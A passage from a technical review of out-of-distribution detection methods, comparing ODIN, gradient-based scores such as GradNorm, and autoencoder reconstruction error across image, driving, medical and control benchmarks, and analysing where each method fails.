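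The gap may have a larger gradient on familiar images partly because the gap itself is larger. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the gap equals ∇g · x, so among images of similar brightness, those with a larger gap tend to have a larger gradient. This cannot be the whole explanation, because familiar images still had larger gradients than unfamiliar images with equal scores.

### The 2017 results

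ODIN outperformed earlier OOD detectors in 2017. The table gives the FPR95, so lower is better. TinyImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Classifier | OOD images | Plain confidence | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 38.9% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% |
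| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 82.2% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% |
| 80 classes of CIFAR-100, DenseNet | The other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |

The last row is the purest test of detecting unknown classes, because all the images come from the same dataset and differ only in what they show. ODIN gained just three points there. Liang and colleagues show an image of a red pepper, from one of the 20 unknown classes, that produced almost the same logits as an image of an apple, from a known class.

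The larger gains came from images that also differed in how they were collected or processed. For example, a small crop from a TinyImageNet photograph often shows only a fragment of an object. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, leaves out two of ODIN's test sets of shrunken images because obvious artefacts make the images trivial to detect.

### How much of the gain came from the gradient

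Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature and step size by searching over ten temperatures T and 21 step sizes ε. For each OOD source, they held out 1,000 images and chose the pair with the lowest FPR95 on them. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, they selected T = 1,000 for every source and ε = 0.0014 for most. For cropped images from LSUN, a collection of scenes, they selected ε = 0, which means no step.

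The settings chosen for one source were also tested on the others, so the results with ε = 0 show what temperature achieves without a gradient.

| OOD images | Plain confidence | T = 1,000, no step | T = 1,000, ε = 0.0014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 33.6% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
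| iSUN scenes, shrunk | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |

Temperature scaling alone produced 28 of the 30 points gained on the cropped TinyImageNet images. The gradient step roughly halved the remaining FPR95 on the three sets of shrunken images but increased it on the LSUN crops. The settings reported for a handwritten-digit classifier also had ε = 0.

In the table, settings transferred fairly well between sources, but these sources all differed from CIFAR-10 in similar ways. For the 20 unknown classes of CIFAR-100, the search chose T = 1 and a step of at most 0.0002 for all three networks, which is close to using the plain confidence. A developer who had tuned ODIN on TinyImageNet would have used quite different settings, so even the three-point gain depended on having examples of the unknown classes.

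Later work avoids tuning on the test source. Generalized ODIN (Hsu et al., 2020) needs no OOD images, but it changes how the classifier is trained, so it is not post-hoc. *OpenOOD v1.5* keeps the original method and tunes it on OOD images whose classes do not appear in the test. Choosing those images still requires a guess about what unfamiliar images will look like.

### Gradients with respect to the weights

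A gradient with respect to the weights measures how training on an input would change the network. Computing it requires a label, and a new input has none, so each method has to construct one.

In *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018) use the predicted class as the label, so the loss is −log p, where p is the confidence. A large gradient means the network would need much re-learning if its answer were true. They call this "re-learning stress" and use it as a measure of uncertainty.

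They trained ten small networks on handwritten digits and compared the length of this gradient with simpler scores. The table gives the average AUROC for separating correctly classified digits from other inputs.

| Score | Misclassified digits | Handwritten letters | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 97.8% | 87.6% | 93.0% |
| Entropy of the probabilities | 97.7% | 88.4% | 93.5% |
| Length of the weight gradient | 97.8% | 87.3% | 91.1% |

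The gradient did no better than the confidence. With two classes, the gradient's length is 1 − p times the length of the gap's gradient, where p is the confidence, so it tends to be small wherever the confidence is high. A regression that combined the entropy with gradient measurements from every layer raised the AUROC on letters slightly, to 89.3%.

Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, compute gradients using a label that did not appear in training, such as one that marks every class as correct. They reason that the network only has to link existing features to this label if the input is familiar, but also has to learn new features if it is unfamiliar. Unfamiliar inputs should therefore produce larger gradients, and they did in a network trained on handwritten digits.

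Their detector is a small network that takes the gradient sizes from all layers. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of house numbers as the OOD data, it reached an AUROC of 99.8%, compared with 94.9% for ODIN and 88.3% for plain confidence. However, they trained it on gradients from both datasets, including the OOD source. A detector trained this way can also learn whether large or small gradients indicate unfamiliar inputs, so its success is weak evidence for the reasoning behind it.

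### GradNorm

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, start from the opposite intuition. Their score, GradNorm, uses a uniform target that gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform target to the network's probabilities,

D = −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ − log K

which is zero when the probabilities are uniform and grows as they become more concentrated. They expect a familiar input to produce a confident prediction, which the network would have to change a great deal to make uniform. A large gradient therefore counts as a sign of familiarity. GradNorm is the 1-norm of the gradient of D with respect to the weights of the last layer.

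They compared it with other scores on a network trained on ImageNet. The OOD images showed plants and animals, scenes from two collections, and textures. The energy score in the table is log Σₖ exp(zₖ), which tends to be large when at least one logit is large.

| Score | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 76.96% | 79.29% |
| ODIN | 72.99% | 82.56% |
| Energy | 71.03% | 82.74% |
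| GradNorm | 54.70% | 86.31% |

Huang and colleagues found that the input step did not improve ODIN on ImageNet, so they set ε = 0 and used only its high temperature. Their comparison with ODIN therefore does not test one kind of gradient against another.

A replication of Lee and AlRegib's method used random noise instead of real OOD images to train the detector, and its FPR95 was 70.15%. Without training examples from the OOD dataset used for testing, the method lost most of its advantage.

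GradNorm's result depends on design choices that the intuition behind it does not determine. Using the gradients of all layers raised the FPR95 to 69.35%, and using the Euclidean norm instead of the 1-norm raised it to 76.83%, about the same as when using the confidence. Within one family of networks, the FPR95 was 55.84% for one of the smaller networks and 66.20% for the largest. Huang and colleagues tested these variants on the same four OOD collections as the main comparison, which may make the chosen version look somewhat better than it would on new data.

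### The same score without a gradient

The last layer computes the logits as z = Wᵀh + b, where h is the vector of features from the previous layer. The derivative of D with respect to the logit of class k is pₖ − 1/K. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the weight that connects feature i to class k is hᵢ(pₖ − 1/K). Adding the absolute values over all features and classes gives

GradNorm = (Σᵢ |hᵢ|) · (Σₖ |pₖ − 1/K|)

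The first factor is the total size of the features, and the second measures how far the probabilities are from uniform. A single forward pass gives both. For example, if the features are 2, 0 and 1.5, the first factor is 3.5. If the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, the second is 1.21, and the score is 3.5 × 1.21, or about 4.2.

Huang and colleagues derived this formula to explain why the score works. On ImageNet, the FPR95 was 71.00% for the feature size alone, 73.18% for the distance from uniform alone and 54.70% for their product.

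The formula also explains why the target determines the direction of the score. If the predicted class serves as the label, as Oberdiek and colleagues proposed, the second factor becomes 2(1 − p), where p is the confidence. For ten classes that share the remaining probability equally, the factors are:

| Confidence | Predicted class as target | Uniform target |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
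| 90% | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 1.78 |

For the same network and input, a confident prediction thus gives a small gradient when the target is the predicted class and a large one when the target is uniform. Huang and colleagues observed this reversal on ImageNet and found that the uniform target worked much better than the predicted class. Its FPR95 was 48 points lower on one of the scene collections. This is partly because the feature size tends to be larger for familiar images, which reinforces the second factor when the target is uniform and works against it when the target is the predicted class.

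### The case against gradients, and its limits

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, argue that gradient detectors work because they combine the features with the output probabilities, and that computing a gradient adds nothing. They tested several such scores, including one of their own, ExGrad. For each class, ExGrad takes the size of the gradient of log pₖ, then averages these sizes using the network's own probabilities as weights. For the last layer this equals

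ExGrad = 2 (Σᵢ |hᵢ|) · Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

With two classes, the second factor is 2p(1 − p), the same dependence on confidence as in the input gradient of the probability.

The small benchmarks in the next table are all six ordered pairs of three datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10). The ImageNet benchmark is the one Huang and colleagues used. All figures are average AUROCs, and the gradient scores use the last layer.

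| Score | Gradient? | Small benchmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | no | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| Distance from uniform | no | 93.5% | 81.6% |
| Energy | no | 91.0% | 82.7% |
| Feature size × energy | no | 89.6% | 87.9% |
| GradNorm | yes | 90.6% | 86.4% |
| ExGrad | yes | 92.5% | 69.4% |

On the small benchmarks, GradNorm's second factor reached 93.5% alone, compared with 90.6% for the full score. It beat the plain confidence by only 0.3 points, and results varied much more than that between pairs of datasets. These results are better evidence that feature size did not help on average than that the second factor beats the plain confidence.

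On ImageNet, multiplying the distance from uniform by the feature size, which gives GradNorm, raised the AUROC from 81.6% to 86.4%. GradNorm therefore used information from the features there that the probabilities alone do not contain. Multiplying the energy by the feature size gave an even better result, again without a gradient.

ExGrad's poor result on ImageNet puzzled Igoe and colleagues. Judging from its formula, one possible cause is that familiar images tend to have larger features, which raise the score, but a smaller sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ), which lowers it.

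They also tested Lee and AlRegib's idea that gradients reveal missing features. They added one training example from each class to the loss, so that lowering the loss would require the network to keep classifying known images correctly. If the idea were right, gradients from the whole network, including the layers that extract features, should have detected unfamiliar images better than gradients from the last layer alone. The whole-network gradients did much worse, with an average AUROC of 78.7% against 92.5% for the last layer.

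The objection is strongest for last-layer scores, where the formula proves the gradient is unnecessary. An input gradient depends on the weights of every layer, and the features and probabilities from a single forward pass do not determine it. Igoe and colleagues did not test ODIN's input step, which improved detection on several of the 2017 datasets. Whether that improvement justifies the extra passes depends on the results of broader tests.

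### The OpenOOD comparisons

*OpenOOD v1.5* compares temperature scaling, ODIN and GradNorm on the same trained networks. It divides the out-of-distribution images into near-OOD images, which are hard to tell from familiar ones, and far-OOD images, which are easier. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains photographs of other objects, and the far group contains digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the researchers grouped the datasets by how well detectors did on them. Each cell gives the near-OOD AUROC and then the far-OOD AUROC.

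| Familiar data | Confidence | Temperature scaling | ODIN | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0%, 90.7% | 88.1%, 91.0% | 82.9%, 88.0% | 54.9%, 57.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3%, 77.8% | 80.9%, 78.7% | 79.9%, 79.3% | 70.1%, 69.1% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 83.3%, 90.1% | 83.7%, 90.8% | 80.3%, 91.7% | 72.8%, 84.3% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.0%, 85.2% | 77.1%, 87.6% | 74.8%, 89.5% | 73.0%, 90.3% |

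ODIN did worse than plain confidence on near-OOD images on every dataset, and better on far-OOD images on every dataset except CIFAR-10. GradNorm had the lowest near-OOD AUROC on every dataset, but the highest far-OOD AUROC of the four methods on full ImageNet. Temperature scaling was slightly better than plain confidence in all eight comparisons, although the differences on CIFAR-10 were within the variation between training runs. It also needs no OOD images for tuning.

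The largest raw logit, which needs neither a temperature nor a gradient, did about as well as ODIN on far-OOD images from the full ImageNet (89.6%) and better on near-OOD ones (76.5%). The input step may have hurt ODIN there. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which follows the OpenOOD protocol, lists only two step sizes for ODIN, 0.0014 and 0.0028, so a search restricted to those values always includes the step.

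Generalized ODIN also had mixed results. It did better than ODIN on CIFAR-10, with 89.1% on near-OOD and 95.5% on far-OOD images, but worse on the full ImageNet, with 70.8% and 85.5%.

GradNorm's result on CIFAR-10 is close to guessing, yet Huang and colleagues had reported an average AUROC of 93.1% with the same familiar data. They used ResNet-20, where OpenOOD uses ResNet-18, and partly different OOD images. The OpenOOD network's confidence still separated the images well, and GradNorm's second factor depends on the same probabilities, so the feature size was probably uninformative or misleading in that network. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that GradNorm ignores the statistics of the features on familiar data. GradNorm therefore cannot account for whether large features are typical of familiar images in a given network.

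The ranking changes again if a detector also has to accept altered images of known classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* includes a test that counts blurred, restyled and newly collected ImageNet photographs as familiar. In this test, the detection score for confidence fell to 60.8% on near-OOD and 72.3% on far-OOD images, while GradNorm's fell less, to 62.7% and 83.5%. Blur lowers the classifier's confidence on known classes, which makes them look unfamiliar, but it may affect the feature size less. A user who expects poor image quality could therefore prefer GradNorm to confidence, although neither does well on near-OOD images.

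A detector that leads on one dataset can fall behind on another. ASH, which removes and rescales some of a network's features, had the highest far-OOD AUROC of all the post-hoc methods on the full ImageNet, 95.7%, but only 78.5% on CIFAR-10. The researchers conclude that no single method is best.

### New detectors and differently trained networks

Two successors of ODIN, IODIN (2024) and AdaSCALE (2025), use gradients to alter the input. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that they need additional forward and backward passes. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) works on the features instead of the pixels, using the output's sensitivity to each feature. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) groups Gradient Short-Circuit with methods that change a network's features after training, and asks when such a change can be expected to improve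 the ranking of inputs.

Gursoy and Mansard (2026) argue in *TriScore* that a detector that relies on a single signal, such as confidence or gradients, is vulnerable to attacks that change the classifier's decisions but preserve that signal. Their score combines the energy, the fragility of the decision near the class boundary, and the consistency of the output when the image is transformed. It needs familiar validation images but no OOD images. On four ImageNet-scale networks, its average AUROC against attacks not adapted to it was higher than that of 15 other post-hoc methods, and it was competitive on ordinary OOD benchmarks.

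Unknown classes that resemble known ones are still hard to detect. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that post-hoc methods often stop improving on such classes and that many are sensitive to the features the network has learned.

The network's training may matter more than the choice of detector. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tested 21 detectors, including temperature scaling, ODIN and GradNorm, on 56 ImageNet networks. All the networks had the same ResNet-50 design but different training. A statistical analysis attributed the variation in AUROC to these sources:

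| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Type of OOD data | 34% |
| Particular pairing of network and detector | 21% |
| Network, averaged over detectors | 10% |
| Detector, averaged over networks | 7% |
| Other combinations and unexplained variation | 28% |

The share for pairings is three times the share for detectors alone, so a detector that works well on one network can work poorly on another with the same design and classes. A benchmark ranking is therefore weak evidence of how detectors will rank on a network trained differently.

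Higher classifier accuracy did not reliably come with better OOD detection. The standard network had an accuracy of 76.2% and an average AUROC of 89.1% across detectors and OOD datasets. A newer training recipe raised the accuracy to 80.9% but lowered the average AUROC to 74.3%. Calibration was also only weakly related to detection. Across all the networks, the rank correlation between expected calibration error and AUROC was only −0.17, and it came almost entirely from networks trained on adversarial inputs.

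## Reconstruction error: scoring an input by how well an autoencoder copies it

Reconstruction error comes from a separate autoencoder, whereas temperature scaling and input gradients both start from the classifier's output. The autoencoder should copy an input well if it resembles the training data and poorly if it doesn't. Training the autoencoder requires no labels and leaves the classifier unchanged.

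### Building the autoencoder and setting a threshold

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an input x with d components into a code, which is a shorter list of numbers, and the decoder turns the code into a copy x̂ of the original size. The latent space is the space of possible codes. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, for example, compress the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit to 50 numbers. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the mean squared error (MSE), averaged over familiar inputs:

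MSE(x) = (1/d) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

*Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) explains why an autoencoder needs some restriction. Without one, it could learn to return every input unchanged, and the error would be zero for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. A narrow latent space prevents this because the code can't hold every detail of an arbitrary image. Training error is then lowest when the code records how familiar inputs differ from each other. A denoising autoencoder is restricted in a different way, by having to return clean versions of inputs with added noise.

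The detector works in four steps.

1. Train the autoencoder on familiar inputs only, ideally those that trained the classifier.
2. Compute the MSE of held-out familiar inputs and choose a high percentile, such as the 99th, as the threshold.
3. Copy each new input and compute its MSE.
4. If the MSE is above the threshold, reject the input or switch to a safer fallback.

A threshold at the 99th percentile of error on the held-out set rejects about 1% of familiar inputs, with some sampling error. It does not determine how many unfamiliar inputs pass. Some researchers take the percentile from the training inputs instead. An autoencoder usually copies those better than new ones, so the threshold is too low and the detector rejects more than 1% of new familiar inputs.

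The reconstruction score also depends on the distance measure. In *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019) added noise to one copy of a road image and brightened another. The MSE was 91.7 for the noisy image and 90.6 for the brighter one, although the brighter image looks much more like the original. The structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches and equals 1 for identical images, was 0.64 for the noisy image and 0.98 for the brighter one.

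### An example with two components

Suppose familiar inputs have two components and lie close to the line through (0, 0) and (1, 1). An autoencoder with a one-number code can store the average of the two components and return that average twice. For the input (1.2, 0.8) the code is 1 and the copy is (1, 1), so

MSE = (0.2² + 0.2²) / 2 = 0.04

If the distances of familiar inputs from the line are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the 99th percentile of the MSE is 0.033. The detector therefore rejects (1.2, 0.8) but accepts (1.1, 0.9), which has an MSE of 0.01.

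This autoencoder does the same thing as principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Keeping only the first component projects every input onto the line. Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* cites a 1989 proof by Baldi and Hornik that a linear autoencoder with N code units learns to represent the first N principal components. The autoencoder's reconstruction error measures how far an input extends in the discarded directions, where the training data hardly vary. Position along the line doesn't affect the error, so even (1000, 1000) has an error of zero.

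An autoencoder with nonlinear layers can keep different directions in different places, which lets it follow data that lie along a curve.

### What the error reveals about density

A small error does not necessarily mean that an input is common, in the sense that the probability density p(x) is high. *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (Alain and Bengio, 2012) proves a different relationship for denoising autoencoders.

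Suppose training adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every component. Many clean inputs could have produced a given noisy input x, and the copy with the lowest expected squared error is their average. More of these candidates lie on the side of x where the data are denser, which pulls the average slightly to that side. For small σ, the best possible copy is

x̂ ≈ x + σ² ∇ log p(x)

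The vector from the input to its copy therefore points towards more likely inputs. Its length depends on how steeply the log density changes at x, not on how high the density is.

The two bell-shaped classes from the discussion of confidence, with centres at −2 and +2 and standard deviations of 1, show the consequence. With σ = 0.1:

| Input x | Density | Gradient of log density | Copy minus input |
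|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.200 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 0.121 | −1.00 | −0.010 |

An input at 3 is more than twice as common as one at 0 but has a larger reconstruction error. At 0, the pulls towards the two classes cancel, so the autoencoder copies the input perfectly. The two classes are also equally likely there, so an input that no classifier can label reliably gets the best score.

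Alain and Bengio observed the same effect in an autoencoder trained on points along a spiral. The reconstruction error was close to zero on the spiral and halfway between its arms, where there were no data. They trained the network several times and selected two of the best-looking results, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but does not measure how often the effect occurs.

We can still compare the densities of two inputs by adding up the gradient along a path from one to the other, which gives the difference in log density. In the example, the total from 2 to 0 is −1.31, which correctly makes the density at 0 about 27% of the density at 2. The autoencoder has to copy many inputs instead of one, and it has to be accurate along the whole path.

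The theorem covers the best possible copying function as the noise approaches zero. Alain and Bengio prove a similar result for a penalty on the copy's sensitivity to the input. They expect other restricted autoencoders to behave similarly, but give only an intuitive argument. The one-number autoencoder above partly fits this expectation. Its copy of (1.2, 0.8) lies in the direction of denser data, but it never moves an input along the line, even where data on the line are rare.

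A diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, can replace the autoencoder. It learns to remove noise at many noise levels and does so step by step. To score an input, a user adds noise to it, lets the model remove the noise, and compares the result with the original. Adding more noise destroys more of the input's detail, much as using a narrower code does in an autoencoder.

Heavier noise can also remove the misleading zero in the table. We can show this with an ideal one-step denoiser for the same two classes, trained with σ = 1, by adding noise of +1 and then −1 to each input. For an input of 0, the denoiser returns 1.26 and −1.26, a squared error of 1.59 each time. The average squared error is 0.40 for an input of 2 and 0.54 for an input of 3, so among these three inputs, those with higher density now have lower error. The result depends on the amount of noise, which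 the user has to choose.

### Driving with a reconstruction check

Reconstruction error has given some of its best results in vehicles that steer by camera, where familiar images vary little and there is a safe fallback.

Pomerleau tested the idea in the early 1990s on a network that steered a road vehicle from 30 × 32 pixel images. He added outputs that had to reproduce the image from the same hidden units that determined the steering. He trained the network on several hundred images from about three minutes of human driving, then tested it on a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single lane and became a two-lane street. The reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.92 with the difference between the network's steering and a person's. Much of that correlation may reflect the one change from familiar to unfamiliar road, since consecutive images are not independent tests.

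The vehicle also used the score to choose between networks trained on different kinds of road. It drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. The steering network itself has to learn to copy its input, so this design is not post-hoc. Pomerleau considered giving the copying task its own hidden units but did not know whether the error would then still predict steering mistakes.

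In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) used a separate autoencoder to choose how a robot avoided collisions. The robot used a neural network when the autoencoder's error was low and a cautious fallback when it was high. It travelled 50% faster in familiar kinds of environment than with the fallback alone, and in unfamiliar ones it slowed down and collected images for further training. Chen and colleagues say that the robot was a model car driving in a hallway and that the threshold was the 99th percentile of the training errors. They attribute the method's success partly to the uniform appearance of hallways.

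Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, counted actual failures in a driving simulator. They trained three driving networks and several autoencoders on three tracks in normal conditions. They ran 72 simulations of two laps each, most of them in darkness, rain, snow, fog or a combination of these. Their detector averaged the reconstruction error over recent frames so a single odd image would not raise an alarm. They set the alarm threshold by fitting a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving.

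The detector predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead, with false alarms in 1% of normal driving. A prediction counted only if the alarm came more than four seconds before the failure, which would leave time to brake or hand over control.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

The same simulations show that unfamiliar scenes are only loosely associated with failures. For one driving network, the alarm threshold was set to allow 5% false alarms in normal conditions. In bad weather and darkness, the alarm sounded in 149 of the 196 short periods that preceded a failure and in 304 of the 2,274 that did not. Two thirds of these alarms were therefore false, although the scenes that triggered the false alarms may well have been unfamiliar.

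An autoencoder trained only on inputs contains no information about the classifier, so two classifiers with the same training images would get identical warnings even if one were right on 95% of foggy photographs and the other on 50%. Chen and colleagues likewise point out that their detector tests whether an image resembles the training data, and that a steering network may handle an unusual image correctly. They note that the shape of the clouds or the colour of a shop sign should not affect steering, but an autoencoder has to copy both.

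An autoencoder can also make the opposite mistake and accept a familiar-looking input that the classifier gets wrong. Rausch and colleagues first repeated an earlier test in which an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits rejected all 100 images of letters and accepted all 100 digits. They then left the digits 2, 3 and 5 out of the training data. A classifier trained on only the other seven digits must mislabel every 2, 3 and 5, yet the autoencoder accepted 83% of them. The strokes of a 3 resemble those of an 8 or a 9, so a code that can represent the known digits can also represent much of a 3.

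The classifier's own confidence had the opposite pattern. With a threshold of 99%, it accepted only 14% of the unknown digits but 69% of the letters. A system could use both scores and reject an input if either one is suspicious, but this would cause more false alarms.

### Bringing the classifier into the check

Rausch and colleagues tried two remedies. The first used a narrower code of seven numbers, to match the seven known classes, with wider layers on either side. The second classified both the image and its copy and rejected the image if the two classes differed, which replaces the pixel error with a comparison that depends on the classifier.

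| Method | Unknown digits accepted | Known digits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 14% | 3% |
| Autoencoder, code of 50 numbers | 83% | almost none |
| Autoencoder, code of 7 numbers | 8% | 8% |
| Class of image against class of copy | 0% | 20% |

Each figure is based on 100 images, and the researchers found the best layer sizes by experiment, so the last two rows may overstate performance. Rejecting 20% of known digits would also be a serious drawback for many uses.

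Chen and colleagues instead train the autoencoder to copy maps of the pixels that contribute most to the steering network's output. The average structural similarity between a map and its copy was about 0.7 for held-out images from the same road dataset and almost zero for 500 images from an indoor track. The detector rejected all 500 indoor images, but this is an easy test because a road and an indoor track look very different. Maps computed from road images with added noise were harder to separate from the maps of clean images.

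An autoencoder can also be trained to copy the features that the classifier computes just before its last layer. Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argues that these features keep most of the information relevant to the classes and drop image detail that the autoencoder would otherwise have to copy. However, smaller features also tend to have smaller errors. If every copy is off by 10% of the length of the feature vector, a length of 10 gives a squared error of 1 and a length of 4 gives 0.16. Classifiers often produce smaller features for unfamiliar images, which would make those images look familiar, so Zhou uses a normalised distance.

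With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and cropped TinyImageNet photographs as the OOD data, this method had an FPR95 of 0.2%. ODIN had 17.3% on the same datasets, but with a different network. The crops are among the easier OOD images to detect. Also, an autoencoder that copies the classifier's features cannot detect anything the classifier has discarded.

*ZigZag* (Durasov, Dorndorf and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to the network's answer. It trains a network to give the right answer both with and without that answer as an extra input. In use, the network makes a prediction, receives it as the extra input and predicts again. If the first prediction is wrong, the network receives a combination of input and answer that did not occur in training, so the second prediction is likely to differ. On validation images of digits and CIFAR photographs, the distance between the two predictions had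 a correlation above 0.9 with the true loss. The method requires a changed first layer and new training, so unlike post-hoc methods it cannot be applied to an already trained network.

### Results on patient records and control systems

The results are more mixed for data other than images. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained classifiers to predict deaths in intensive care from 588 features per stay, and compared many uncertainty scores with an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

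One test multiplied a single feature by a factor of 10 to 10,000, as a data error might. For most scores computed from classifiers, AUROC dropped as the factor grew, to well below 50%. The classifiers became more confident about increasingly implausible values, as the theorem on ReLU networks would suggest. The autoencoder was one of the few exceptions to this drop in AUROC, and it was also among the best methods at distinguishing patients in one hospital database from those in another.

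The autoencoder did much worse on groups of patients left out of the training data, such as those with epilepsy, thyroid disorders or planned admissions. Every method failed on these groups except newborns, who differed from the other patients in the most features. Averaging the error over 588 features may be part of the reason. If the features have a standard deviation of 1 and the copy misses one of them by 3, the MSE rises by only 9/588, or 0.015, compared with 16.7 for a feature that grows from 1 to 100 while its copy stays at 1. A clinically important change in a few measurements can therefore be masked by ordinary errors in the rest.

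In the benchmark *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a trained controller for a simulated lunar lander. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs, then introduced nine kinds of fault, including sensor noise, delayed readings and a stuck engine, with 20 runs for each. The table gives the average AUROC for some of the detectors.

| Detector | What it measures | AUROC |
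|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | error in predicting the next state from the current state and action | 87.4% |
| Time-series features | unusual patterns over a window of time | 83.9% |
| Density estimate | how rare the state is | 73.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | differences between several predictors | 72.0% |
| Autoencoder | reconstruction error | 70.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | distance from the average state, scaled by the usual variation | 64.9% |

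The autoencoder ranked fifth of eight detectors. Some faults produce readings that are wrong only in context. For example, a delayed reading is a real state of the lander from a few steps earlier, so it would look normal to a detector that checks one state at a time. The two best detectors use actions or a longer stretch of the run. The benchmark covers one simulated task and one trained controller, and the ranking could differ for others. Mittag and colleagues also warn against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that something is wrong.

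## Unfamiliar inputs that an autoencoder copies well

A reconstruction check misses any unfamiliar input that the autoencoder copies well. Ideally, the error would rise as the density of the training data falls (*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, 2025). Ordinary training does not ensure this, because it lowers the error on familiar inputs without constraining it on others. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, show that the error can be close to zero far outside the training data and in gaps within it.

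### Beyond the edge of the data

The argument starts with a linear autoencoder and has three steps.

1. Training finds the few directions in which the data vary most. Let the columns of V be perpendicular unit vectors along these directions. With the data centred on zero and an input x written as a row, the code is xV and the copy is xVVᵀ.
2. Take any input a = cVᵀ that combines these directions, where c is a list of numbers. Its copy is cVᵀVVᵀ. Since VᵀV is the identity matrix, the copy equals cVᵀ, which is a itself, and the error is zero.
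3. The numbers in c can be as large as we like. Starting at the outer edge of the data and moving outward along the plane, the distance to every training input grows without limit while the error stays at zero.

This is why (1000, 1000) had an error of zero in the earlier example, where familiar inputs lie close to the line through (0, 0) and (1, 1).

A network with ReLU units can behave the same way. If every familiar input lies exactly on that line, one ReLU unit with a suitable constant stays on for all of them and also at (1000, 1000). In larger networks, units stop switching on or off far enough from the data, and the network becomes a single linear function, as in the proof that classifiers grow more confident far from their training data. Bouman and Heskes offer this as an intuition for larger networks and support it with experiments.

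The encoder and decoder may not match perfectly far from the training data. If the copy is 0.1% too short, for example, the mean squared error is 0.0001 at (10, 10) but 1 at (1000, 1000). The error then stays low for a long distance but eventually becomes large. Bouman and Heskes trained a small ReLU autoencoder with a one-number code on 100 points from a two-dimensional bell-shaped distribution. They found a region well outside the data where the error was lower than in much of the area that the data occupied.

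### Between groups of familiar inputs

Sigmoid units level off for large inputs, so an autoencoder built from them cannot keep copying inputs as they move farther from the training data. In the same experiments, a sigmoid autoencoder worked well on a single group of points. With two groups, a band of low error appeared between them, where the units responsible for each group overlapped. Inputs in this band had lower errors than many familiar points. Sigmoid units are also harder to train in deep networks.

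*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) describes a general version of this failure, called join blindness. Suppose every familiar input has the form (a, 0, 0) or (0, b, 0), and a linear autoencoder with a two-number code copies both kinds exactly. It must also copy their sums, so (1, 1, 0) has an error of zero even though it belongs to neither group. The autoencoder still detects (0, 0, 1), which lies outside the plane containing the familiar inputs. Narrowing the code to one number would not help, because the autoencoder could no longer copy both groups and would reject familiar inputs.

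A nonlinear autoencoder can in principle copy the two groups without copying the inputs between them. But training on reconstruction error alone does not penalize it for copying the inputs between them too.

### The test on handwritten digits

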